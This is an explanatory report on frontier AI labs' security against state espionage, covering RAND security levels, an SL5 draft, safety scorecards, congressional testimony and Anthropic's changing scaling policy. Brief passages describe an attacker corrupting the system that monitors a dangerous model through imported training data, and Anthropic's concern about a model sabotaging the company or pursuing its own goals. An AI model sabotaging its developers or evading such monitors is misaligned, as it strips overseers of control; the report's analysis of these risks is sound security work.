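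The draft proposes a network that could link several sites but would have no outside connections. Models that need SL5 would run in "weight enclaves" inside this network. Each enclave would sit in a single building and run only code that the lab has tested and signed. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave. With an illustrative limit of one megabyte per second, each terabyte of a model's weights would take more than 11 days to copy. Staff would have to move anything too large for the connection on encrypted physical media.

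This protection would be expensive for a lab that wants to train one model across several data centres, because the sites exchange huge amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues say such training might be infeasible under the draft's rules. They want to know whether encrypted long-distance links could withstand attacks by a leading state, in which case the rule might be loosened.

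The draft also shows that confidential computing still had large gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for some of their protection, and commercial designs are not built to resist an attacker with physical access to the hardware. Chip makers need years to add such features, so the labs have to press for them early.

The draft's other open questions include how to vet job applicants and training data. A lab can interview applicants and their referees, but it may need the government's help to spot a foreign agent. It also has to use training data from outside, and nobody can yet reliably detect material a sophisticated attacker has planted in it.

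Thiergart and colleagues thank four Anthropic employees, including the deputy head of security, as well as OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind. The list was incomplete and did not imply endorsement, and helping with a draft takes a lab much less effort than building what the draft describes. Still, senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known standalone labs, were contributing to a plan for stopping state spies.

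### Estimates of where the labs stand

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving firmly towards SL3. She thought a few very advanced labs might have started on SL4, while some were much lower. This was her own judgement, and she named no lab in any group. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops. RAND's benchmark rules this out from SL2 upwards, so a lab that kept its most valuable models this way would not meet even SL2.

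A 2026 blog post, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the frontier companies broadly at SL3. The difference could reflect a year of improvement or a more lenient assessment. The post also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Reaching a model isn't the same as copying its weights, but RAND expects a company at SL3 to hold its suppliers to its own standard. If the reports are right, the incident is evidence that a safety-focused lab fell short of SL3, a level well below SL5.

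The Apollo Research member who said that people in AI safety had not thought through the implications of security also estimated that the labs were at least several years away from even a minimal SL5. Outsiders, including hobbyists, write much of the software that researchers use. A lab could write its own replacements, but fewer people would use them, so more of their flaws would go unnoticed. The lab would also have to hire engineers to write them, any of whom could be a spy. Changing habits also takes time, particularly at companies whose staff enjoy gossiping about work.

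He also thought many researchers underestimated how much strict security would slow their work, and that they should worry more about sabotage. A lab can set fairly tight limits on what leaves an isolated network, but training requires bringing in large amounts of data. An attacker could use that data to corrupt the system that monitors a dangerous model for misbehaviour, and cause a catastrophe without stealing anything. He still saw value in defences that would not stop China, because they would reduce the number of groups able to steal a model, and a state that stole one might at least keep it from terrorists.

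He did not accuse his colleagues of opposing security or being lenient toward China. He based his view of the labs on general reasoning and RAND's list of measures, not on an inspection.

All these experts agree that the labs are not secure against state attackers, but they all use RAND's scale and several belong to the same professional circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent assessments would be. Vijay Bolina, the former Google DeepMind security chief, advised RAND in 2024, co-wrote the 2026 agenda and helped the task force. Phil Venables, formerly head of security at Google Cloud, contributed to all three projects. People with such jobs know a great deal about how labs work, but none of these publications contains an audit that a reader could check.

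### Scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, publishes the best-known ratings of the labs. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and information sharing. None of the six areas is dedicated to security. The closest is probably safety frameworks, the published policies that link a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

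| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

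Anthropic, the lab that most advertises its concern for safety, ranks first in the index, and Meta and xAI come well behind the top three. If safety-focused labs were unusually careless about security, one might expect the ranking to show some sign of it. But the index is only a rough test of this. Thiergart said that most people see Google as a leader in security, yet Google DeepMind ranks third, because a company can guard its servers well and still lose marks for what it publishes or how it is governed.

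The ratings also depend heavily on what the labs write about themselves. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) credited Anthropic's framework with clearly defining which attackers its security should stop, and with requiring access controls, monitoring and audits. The evidence was Anthropic's own policy and its published report on a model. A lab could earn the same credit yet carry out the policy badly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

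Companies can also change their published policies, so a grade for a framework applies only to its current version. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

A second scorecard, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), rates the policies of twelve developers and finds them much weaker than risk management in older industries. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice from each of its competitors would have scored only 54%. The commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them, which limits how much any rating of published policies can show about security.

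### What witnesses told Congress

Four former officials discussed Chinese espionage against AI companies at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that they mostly criticised the government.

Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that frontier AI companies were now an obvious target for China's Ministry of State Security and that America had to rethink counterintelligence. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American companies. Seth Jones, a former Special Operations Command official, thought many individual states were poorly equipped to deal with Chinese spying. Ben Buchanan, who advised Joe Biden on AI, criticised the Trump administration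 for loosening restrictions on chip exports to China. According to Defense One, the White House had created no dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI equivalent to its orders on quantum technology.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, gave the same committee a similar assessment. In his testimony, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he complained that Washington had received years of warnings about China and made far too few changes. He identified hacking, compromised insiders and distillation as the main threats to frontier labs. No private company, he said, could match the capabilities and intelligence of a hostile state. He asked the government to share classified warnings and help with vetting, and said the labs should in turn meet serious standards for access, monitoring and suppliers.

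Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, was more critical of the labs. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told the House committee on China in April that the protection of model weights was "likely insufficient". He relied on Gladstone's report that insiders believed states were regularly stealing weights, and offered no independent evidence. He also said that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted Linwei Ding's thefts at Google, but the trial evidence did not support this claim.

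More specifically, he complained that labs used severance and non-disclosure agreements that kept researchers from telling policymakers about security problems. He wanted Congress to protect whistleblowers. He also found the government unprepared. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, had only 20 to 30 full-time staff and had received $30 million in total since 2023. A recent defence law had told the Pentagon to write security standards for AI, but it set no deadline and covered only the Pentagon's contractors.

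Mahmood suggested extending those standards to every large American developer and having the National Security Agency lead voluntary exercises against the labs' defences. These would test a lab's actual systems, which neither the scorecards nor the published estimates have done.

Neither Feith nor Mahmood blamed safety advocates or people who cooperate with Chinese scientists, and Defense One reports no such criticism from the July witnesses. These experts had little reason to withhold it, since several came from conservative institutions and all were speaking about the danger from China. Mahmood praised Aschenbrenner, who came from the safety community, for seeing the problem early. He also quoted Anthropic's security chief, who said in 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the model weights.

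## What safety researchers, funders and non-profits did about lab security

In February 2018, more than six years before Aschenbrenner's essay, Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time information security expert to help the organisations it funded. It was still looking in June 2019. The foundation is one of the main funders of AI safety research and has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

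Two of its staff, Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), described the search in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for "global catastrophic risk"). They expected states and other attackers to make increasingly sophisticated attempts to steal technology from leading AI projects. A theft could let someone malicious or careless be the first to use the most advanced AI. It could also speed up a race between developers and leave too little time for alignment research and testing. Aschenbrenner made much the same argument five years later.

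As far as Zabel and Muehlhauser knew, this was already a common view among people who had spent several years studying advanced AI strategy. If they were right, the community can't claim it didn't know, and whether it neglected lab security depends on what people did with that knowledge.

Open Philanthropy's staff gave several reasons for failing to hire a security expert. Such experts could earn six- or seven-figure salaries elsewhere, often while managing large teams and gaining more prestige. The job didn't match any standard role, and the staff knew too little about security to judge candidates well. They also worried about giving a newcomer access to sensitive information, and about grantees feeling obliged to work with whomever their funder hired. A foundation can offer more pay if it wants someone enough, so the failure is some evidence that security was not its top priority, though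 the other obstacles would have been harder to remove with money.

The two estimated demand for about 3 to 15 security experts focused on catastrophic risks, mostly to work on AI. They thought demand would more likely than not pass 25 within ten years, and could plausibly pass 75. They hoped that people who already cared about these risks would train in security, partly because such people might focus more on defending against state attackers. They didn't name China or any other country as an attacker.

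### China enters the argument

In May 2022, Jeffrey Ladish of Anthropic's security team and Lennart Heim of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published the follow-up on the same forum. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* does mention China. It notes that Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013. It adds that China used automated propaganda against Taiwan's elections in 2018 and could plausibly want to steal a language model like GPT-3 for the same purpose.

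They thought it quite likely that states would increasingly target organisations developing AGI, for military advantage, for profit, or because an intelligence service had come to believe the safety community's arguments about AGI. Chip and software suppliers were also at risk, they wrote, as were researchers who advised on AI policy. They considered current security measures insufficient, and wrote that protecting a lab was difficult against ordinary criminals and extremely difficult against a state. They called staff training and background checks essential, and asked the alignment and governance community to "take information security seriously now" because it is hard to add later.

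An Anthropic employee warned safety researchers about theft by states, citing Chinese examples, two years before critics accused the researchers of ignoring the threat.

The advice reached a wider audience in April 2023, when 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, added information security to its most recommended paths. Its announcement, *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023), listed the theft of a powerful AI model among the dangers, because the model could end up with people far more reckless than its developers. AI labs had told 80,000 Hours that security roles were very important but hard to fill. The announcement mentions "a range of actors with varying motives" but no particular country. 80,000 Hours also ran a podcast interview about lab security with Nova DasSarma, who was working on ways to contain advanced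 models. The interview summary described the state of the art as "nowhere near good enough".

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made security one of four parts of his plan for managing advanced AI, alongside alignment research, standards backed by monitoring, and a successful, careful AI lab. He worried that careless people would steal a model from careful ones and rush to use it, and he thought that protecting a model from a well-resourced espionage effort could take far more than a business would normally do. Writing about countries in general terms, he thought things could go very badly if the wrong ones took the lead in AI, but he also worried that people might focus on that danger too much. A critic could see this second worry as a sign of the attitude behind the alleged neglect, although Karnofsky argued for stronger security in the same essay.

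Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also put improving security at the top labs first among five projects it named as especially promising, from a list of twenty ways to reduce existential risk. Its staff described the list as quick and preliminary.

### Ladish's talk of February 2024

The closest match to Aschenbrenner's chapter is a talk Ladish gave at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco area in February 2024, four months before the chapter appeared. Ladish had left Anthropic in 2022 and was running Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The lightly edited text, Ladish (2024), *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, came out about five months after the talk.

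Two of his main examples were thefts by Chinese hackers. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, and the hackers got many of the designs by first breaking into less secure contractors. Chinese state hackers also took 22 million records from the American government's personnel office, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. The CIA kept its own records elsewhere, so China could look for CIA officers by checking which supposed diplomats were missing from the stolen files. The United States had to withdraw a number of agents.

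Ladish also listed organisations that Chinese state hackers had broken into during 2023. He said that most state attacks are never detected, and that most names on leaked National Security Agency target lists never appear in public reports of hacking.

His informed guess was that most labs were between SL2 and SL3, when they needed SL5. Reaching SL5 might take five years of research and cost roughly a third of an AI company's budget, though he had little confidence in the cost estimate. A lab that paid this much would fall behind competitors that didn't, so he expected companies to stop short of SL5 unless the government helped. He thought states had probably already stolen weights or other crucial secrets, but he offered no evidence of a particular theft.

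This talk contains most of Aschenbrenner's case about weights, including the competitive trap and the need for government involvement. It was given at a conference of the movement that critics say wasn't interested in lab security. *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (Filan, 2024), a podcast episode published on 30 April, also before Aschenbrenner's essay, covered the security of model weights and how labs could improve it.

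### Evidence of neglect from the same circles

Several of these people complained that too little was happening. Ladish recalled that in 2022 he and Ben Mann were the only members of Anthropic's security team, both part-time. He was also trying to recruit more people to the field, and found it "a very nervous place to be emotionally". That was a very small team for a company whose founders worried about catastrophe, even a year or so after it opened. By February 2024 the team had grown to a few dozen people and Anthropic planned to double it soon.

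A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion gave a similar account after someone proposed spending $100 million a year to hire about ten world-class security experts, and build what they needed, for the community's organisations and labs such as Anthropic. The participant had raised security with a number of these organisations and heard only three answers. Some admitted that their security was unacceptably weak, some thought nobody was targeting them yet, and others said they took security seriously but couldn't find a good person to hire. Acquaintances who shared the participant's concern also said that basically no security professional in the effective altruism community was willing to work on it full-time.

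The remark about professionals is second-hand, and it can't be earlier than 2021, when Anthropic was founded. But it fits the failed 2018 search and Ladish's part-time job, and together the three are fairly good evidence that the community was short of security staff until at least 2022.

Another participant thought the effort might be hopeless. Everyone this person knew in security, including people who worked for the American and Israeli governments, agreed that no feasible amount of spending would stop a determined attempt by the United States, Russia, China or Israel. Aschenbrenner met the same fatalism when he raised the subject. Someone who believes this has a reason to work on other problems that is unrelated to wanting good relations with China.

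Karnofsky also wrote that people concerned about AI risk were not giving security enough attention. He doubted that labs could solve the main problems just by hiring from the existing security industry. In May 2025 Thiergart, who leads the SL5 Task Force, said at an event run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI that "we're probably about three years late". Ladish and Heim had published their appeal three years earlier, in 2022.

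These statements deserve less weight because most of the people who made them were recruiting. Effective altruists look for problems that are important, solvable and neglected, so a writer who wants to attract them to a cause has to argue that it is neglected. Calling a problem neglected implies that one more person would make a difference, but not always that somebody is to blame. Even so, the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Information security* suggests only three items for further reading: the 2019 and 2022 posts, and a podcast interview about electronic voting and surveillance.

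Interest in security careers had grown by the time the forum published *We need non-cybersecurity people too*. In it, a mentor who had spent years advising members on technical careers wrote that many people were now asking how to retrain in security, and warned against an oversupply.

### Counting the people

In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver, a staff member at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on securing AI systems with catastrophic risks in mind. That was equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full-time. The estimate included work on problems other than theft, such as checking how companies use their chips and stopping AI systems from acting without permission.

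About 30 to 40 of these people worked on reaching SL5 or on regulations that would require high security at labs. Chaver used the same method to estimate that 120 to 150 people were securing code written by AI and 150 to 200 were securing critical infrastructure. Chaver judged that protecting AI from human attackers was "highly neglected", apart from hiring people to test a system's defences.

Chaver's figures are rough estimates, made by listing organisations and guessing how many people at each contributed. Chaver called the investigation relatively shallow and was not giving the foundation's official view. The figures probably leave out most of the labs' own security staff, since Anthropic alone had a few dozen by early 2024. The SL5 Task Force counted 100 people on its technical side by March 2026, so either the field has grown or the two counts define a contributor differently. Chaver's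 count also can't show whether Zabel and Muehlhauser's forecast for 2029 is coming true, because they predicted demand for security experts and Chaver counted a wider group.

Chaver also gave reasons someone in AI safety might choose a different problem. A superintelligent AI might get around any security, so alignment could be the only thing worth working on. Security might be too expensive, or fail because people are easy to manipulate. Other fields might be smaller and just as important. Tighter security might also increase other risks, such as concentrating power in a few hands. None of these reasons involves protecting a relationship with Chinese colleagues. This is one person's list, and people don't always admit their motives, but it came from someone at a major funder who was frank about the case against their own proposal.

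### Who helped with the RAND study

The five security levels used in the debate come from a 2024 RAND study, whose acknowledgements name Karnofsky, Heim and RAND's president, Jason Matheny. The acknowledgements show that the three helped in some way, but not that they paid for the study or decided its findings. Ladish had talked to two of the researchers before the full report appeared, and he told his audience that the ten-page interim version was the most exciting thing he had seen in 2023.

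Chaver uses the study as a model of how outsiders can improve lab security. A policy organisation defines the problem, engineers at labs or security companies turn the proposals into something usable, and industry standards or laws then spread them. Chaver thought policy research was the most developed step and that too few organisations outside the labs were doing the engineering. The foundation invited proposals from people who wanted to start such organisations and offered money to those who wanted to move into the field.

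Critics now measure the labs' security against a scale that people from the AI safety community helped with. But the community was better at producing reports and career advice than at finding engineers who could build the defences.

### Security and engagement together

In its list of recommended careers, 80,000 Hours places information security close to work on AI safety and governance in China. This doesn't fit the idea that a wish for good relations with China made people neglect security, since we would then expect those who recommend engagement to be reluctant to recommend security work.

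80,000 Hours recommends the China path because AI could be among the most important parts of the relationship between the United States and China. Its *China-related AI safety and governance* lists building mutual understanding between Chinese and Western actors among the most promising options. Its 2026 guide, *AI security*, attributes most of the worst outcomes from AI to security failures, and its first example is a hostile state that steals model weights to carry out cyberattacks. A career adviser gives up little by recommending both paths, so this is a weaker test than a case in which someone had to choose between them.

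In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote that safe development of advanced AI might require several projects and states to trust one another, and that cryptography might help. One technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A lab might be able to use such methods to show a foreign government how it was using its chips without handing over its secrets. On this view, security experts would make cooperation easier.

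A commenter on Ladish and Heim's post thought that labs could probably keep out most attackers but not the best-resourced states, which could turn employees or tamper with suppliers, so treaties or mutual deterrence might be necessary. The commenter still expected better security to do good overall. This reasoning is risky because someone who expects a treaty to solve the problem may put less effort into defences, though the commenter didn't argue for doing that.

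Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote about states without naming one, and so did Karnofsky in places where China was an obvious example. These omissions are the best evidence here for squeamishness, but the more likely reason is that they were writing general advice, and two of the three documents also discussed biological risks. Ladish and Heim named China, and Ladish made it his main example in front of an effective altruist audience.

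### Toner's testimony

In April 2026, Helen Toner, then interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee about Chinese theft of AI technology. Toner has long been associated with AI safety and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She adapted her statement (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*) from one she had submitted to a House subcommittee in May 2025.

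She thought there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but she didn't want senators to focus only on distillation. Distillation can supply training data and let a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but it can't copy a whole model. Public information doesn't show how much it has helped China, and she thought it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies were keeping up. She wrote that Chinese engineers were "genuinely innovative" and that a policy that assumed they could only steal would be mistaken.

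Toner divided the labs' secrets into the models themselves and the algorithms, data and hardware used to make them. An algorithmic secret may be a single sentence in an internal message. Stolen chip designs are less useful than they sound, because a thief also needs access to advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. She thought distillation that recreates a competitor's training data could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means, in addition to breaking the company's terms of service.

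Toner gave three examples of theft: the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum, the Linwei Ding case, and an attack on Mercor two weeks before her testimony. Mercor supplies training data to leading American AI companies, and the hackers took four terabytes, much of which another developer could probably use. The examples show that people have stolen several kinds of AI secrets, but they are weak evidence of espionage by the Chinese state. OpenAI didn't think a foreign government was behind the forum intrusion, Toner did not link the Mercor attack to China, and four months after she testified the judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage.

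She made seven recommendations:

1. The government should share more threat intelligence with AI companies and learn more from them in return. It should also stop delays in security clearances from keeping lab employees away from information they need.
2. The Justice Department should make clear that companies can work together against distillation and other security threats without breaking antitrust law. Private conversations suggested to Toner that the companies' lawyers were advising them to limit this cooperation.
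3. Congress should consider removing other legal barriers, because state employment laws may discourage the intensive vetting and monitoring that a serious defence against insiders requires.
4. Congress should avoid measures aimed only at distillation, which could hurt American companies or take resources away from worse threats, such as Chinese use of AI in cyberattacks.
5. The FBI and intelligence agencies should find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their campaigns and whether their government helps them.
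6. Officials should push frontier labs to improve their cybersecurity and tell them that it matters as much to American competitiveness as fast innovation.
7. Congress should pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and use existing powers to obtain more information from the labs about their most advanced systems.

Her third recommendation comes closest to addressing the awkward subject of Chinese employees. She wanted "a scalpel", meaning careful decisions about which individuals may see the most sensitive secrets, and opposed broad measures against immigrants because foreign nationals contribute so much to American AI. Critics may think this too gentle, but she was still asking for closer surveillance of lab staff and was willing to discuss espionage.

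Toner also argued that labs must not use the fear of theft as an excuse to keep dangers secret. She wanted them to disclose what their models can do, what goals the models are trained to pursue, why they consider their precautions sufficient, and how far AI is automating their own research. This information overlaps very little with the designs and training methods a rival would want. A company could show the more sensitive parts only to the government, or to an auditor who worked inside its offices under a non-disclosure agreement. She also pointed out that spies can already try to steal anything a lab might disclose, because it is stored on the lab's own systems.

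Toner didn't discuss dialogue with Chinese scientists in her statement, or whether safety advocates had neglected security. She made both appearances after critics first made the charge, so they aren't evidence of what safety advocates were doing before 2024.

### Answers to the charge

Most of the earlier work predates the charge of neglect, so it can't have been written in response. Zabel, Muehlhauser, Ladish and Heim were trying to recruit people and change priorities, not to defend their community's reputation. Their posts are better evidence than a later rebuttal would be, because they didn't yet have a reason to exaggerate their concern.

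A later essay by a member of Apollo Research, *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, cites Aschenbrenner as an example of someone who had already said that labs were a long way from state-proof security, and says that the point "bears repeating". It agrees with him about the labs' defences but does not answer the accusation about safety researchers. The forum post *Against Aschenbrenner* attacks his national-security framing without defending the community's record on security.

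Some safety advocates have also sharply criticised the labs. AI Lab Watch, a blog that assesses AI companies' safety practices, objected that the labs' published policies planned for only SL3 or SL4, even for powerful models, and that companies would probably not keep to them. Like Aschenbrenner, the blog argued that the theft of an AI that greatly speeds up research would leave its developer little room for safety, and it favoured a solid American lead. It didn't consider strong security necessary yet, but warned that a lab couldn't switch to SL5 on the day it needed it.

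## What the safety-focused labs promised and did

In July 2023, almost a year before Aschenbrenner's essay, Anthropic publicly argued that frontier models and the research behind them needed far more protection than other commercial technology. The main proposal in its *Frontier Model Security* (2023) was two-party control, under which nobody has standing access to the systems where a lab trains and runs its models. An engineer who needs access has to give a colleague a business reason and gets in for a limited time. A spy on the staff would therefore have to fool or recruit a second person.

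Anthropic was still putting this in place, and thought that even young labs without much money could do the same. The statement excluded no attackers and mentioned "highly resourced" ones, though it named no country. It set no deadline or test, so nobody could have shown that Anthropic had failed to meet it.

### Who counts as an attacker

Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023 in the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

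The safeguards came in numbered sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers don't correspond to those of RAND's security levels. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers. Anthropic required ASL-3 security for more dangerous models, such as one that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. It has repeatedly revised the policy, including its treatment of state attackers and trusted insiders.

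| Date | Document | State operations aimed at Anthropic | Trusted insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Statement on securing frontier models | Not excluded | Two-party control should limit them |
| October 2024 | Policy, version 2.0 | Outside ASL-3 | Outside ASL-3 only if highly sophisticated and working for a state |
| May 2025 | Policy, version 2.2 | Outside ASL-3; a future ASL-4 would cover them | Outside ASL-3 if they can reach the weights or work for a state |
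| July 2026 | Policy, version 3.4 | Anthropic recommends protection for the whole industry but doesn't promise it alone | Same recommendation; Anthropic also plans to monitor its own staff |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May that year, has the clearest list of attackers. ASL-3 security had to hold against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers using broad, untargeted techniques. It did not have to hold against "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us", whether they devised a new kind of attack or recruited an employee. That exclusion would cover a Chinese intelligence operation against Anthropic.

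The same version widened the exclusion for insiders, with a footnote placing "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. "Sophisticated" here means anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, regardless of skill. Anthropic therefore excluded the employees best placed to steal a model. On this point ASL-3 appears to fall short of RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders.

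Anthropic explained both exclusions. It expected testing to confirm that a model at this level would not make a state much more dangerous. This is plausible, because a government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps amateurs. On insiders, Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people getting access to a model without working safeguards. It thought a trick that defeated the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. For models that could do a junior researcher's work, it worried more about the AI sabotaging the company from inside.

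These reasons make sense for the harms they cover, but they leave out Aschenbrenner's main worry, that a theft would shrink the American lead. Anthropic partly provided for this by reserving ASL-4 security, which would protect against "model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", for AI that could dramatically speed up AI research. But it never published the details, and the next version of the policy stopped defining future levels in this way.

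This is the best documentary evidence for the claim that a safety-focused lab gave state espionage too low a priority. It is also evidence that Anthropic had thought about the problem, since it named the attackers it would not promise to stop. Anthropic's stated reasons concern weapons and sabotage and don't mention relations with China.

### A promise about distillation

In October 2024 Anthropic removed its commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, a change that now looks unfortunate. It said distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but that models under ASL-2 had not yet reached potentially harmful levels of capability. American agencies date DeepSeek's distillation campaigns to late 2024, and by February 2026 Anthropic had reported 16 million suspicious exchanges with its models.

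Anthropic could keep its defences after removing the commitment, and it later caught the campaigns. But the explanation for the removal, like the one for excluding states, covers whether a copied model could help someone cause a catastrophe and leaves out how much copying helps a competitor catch up.

### What ASL-3 added

Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024, calling them non-binding and saying that many of the measures were already in place. It planned several clearance levels for staff, fake model weights as bait for intruders, and regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices. Although the ASL-3 standard is about model weights, Anthropic also planned to restrict which employees could see its training techniques. This would protect algorithmic secrets, which Aschenbrenner thought the labs were leaving exposed.

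Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would take 5–10% of its employees working on security or closely related tasks. The standard also required independent tests of Anthropic's defences by expert hackers, and a written account of how its models would stay protected on other companies' computers.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It described the security half as protection against non-state attackers, and listed two-party authorisation, controls on the software its staff could run, and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The data limits had been one of the more contested measures among RAND's experts.

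Anthropic did not promise to keep out the attackers it excluded, but its defences may still make a state's work harder. A speed limit on data transfers, for example, slows a Chinese agent as much as a criminal.

Anthropic narrowed the definition of ASL-3 in the same month that it announced it had met the standard, which looks suspicious. It may have weakened the standard in order to meet it, or preparing the announcement may have forced its staff to decide exactly what they could honestly claim. The published documents are consistent with both explanations.

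### States come into view as the promises soften

Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains the split as a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point about a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown alone, but Anthropic draws a different conclusion and will argue for the stricter measures without promising to adopt them alone.

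The difference matters most for AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. At that point, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer be able to argue convincingly that stealing its AI wouldn't make even thieves backed by top-tier states much more able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. SL4 is one level below state-proof security, so a top-priority Chinese operation might still succeed.

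Anthropic's own plan for the same stage is to complete "moonshot" research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees. The company sets public goals for such work in a separate roadmap and grades its progress, but calls the goals "not hard commitments".

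Under the 2025 version, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model that dramatically accelerated AI research without at least ASL-4 security. But a footnote allowed it to lower the requirement if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic admitted the risk and pressed the American government to act. Version 3.0 made that exception the default. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that the risks are contained.

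The change came as Anthropic's models were getting close to the thresholds. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, but no security beyond ASL-3, which it already had. Anthropic was therefore not about to miss a security requirement when it rewrote the policy, though the rewrite did free it from the next one.

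The July version also includes an industry-wide recommendation that comes closer than anything else in Anthropic's commitments to the attitude critics suspect. Under it, labs would calibrate their security to attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, so members of such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. If Chinese labs joined, the recommended level of protection against them could fall. Critics would reply that a country can sign an agreement and keep spying. But Anthropic's condition is that the regime be credible, and no such regime exists, so the idea hasn't lowered any defences.

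Later revisions made smaller changes. By April Anthropic had launched its moonshot projects. In July it narrowed its promise to share fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It said some of the information had become too sensitive for a fast-growing company to circulate so widely. The change protects secrets a little better, but fewer employees can now check the company's reasoning.

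### Google DeepMind and OpenAI on paper

Other labs followed Anthropic in publishing policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed the idea on which Anthropic modelled its policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. The policies cover how a company will test its models for severe risks and limit those risks, including through information security.

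In 2024 Google DeepMind placed itself at the lowest level of the security scale in its own Frontier Safety Framework, as Aschenbrenner pointed out. This was embarrassing for a leading lab, though most companies had told outsiders less. The rating is also a poor guide to how Google as a whole compared with younger companies. Axios reported in March 2024 that Google and Microsoft had been investing in counter-espionage programmes for years, unlike the newer AI start-ups.

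OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. AI Lab Watch criticized the companies' policies generally because the labs planned for only SL3 or SL4, even for powerful models. On that assessment, none of them had promised to stop a state's top-priority operation. The labs' hiring and office rules are better evidence of how seriously they took spies from 2024 onwards.

### Former spies and locked floors

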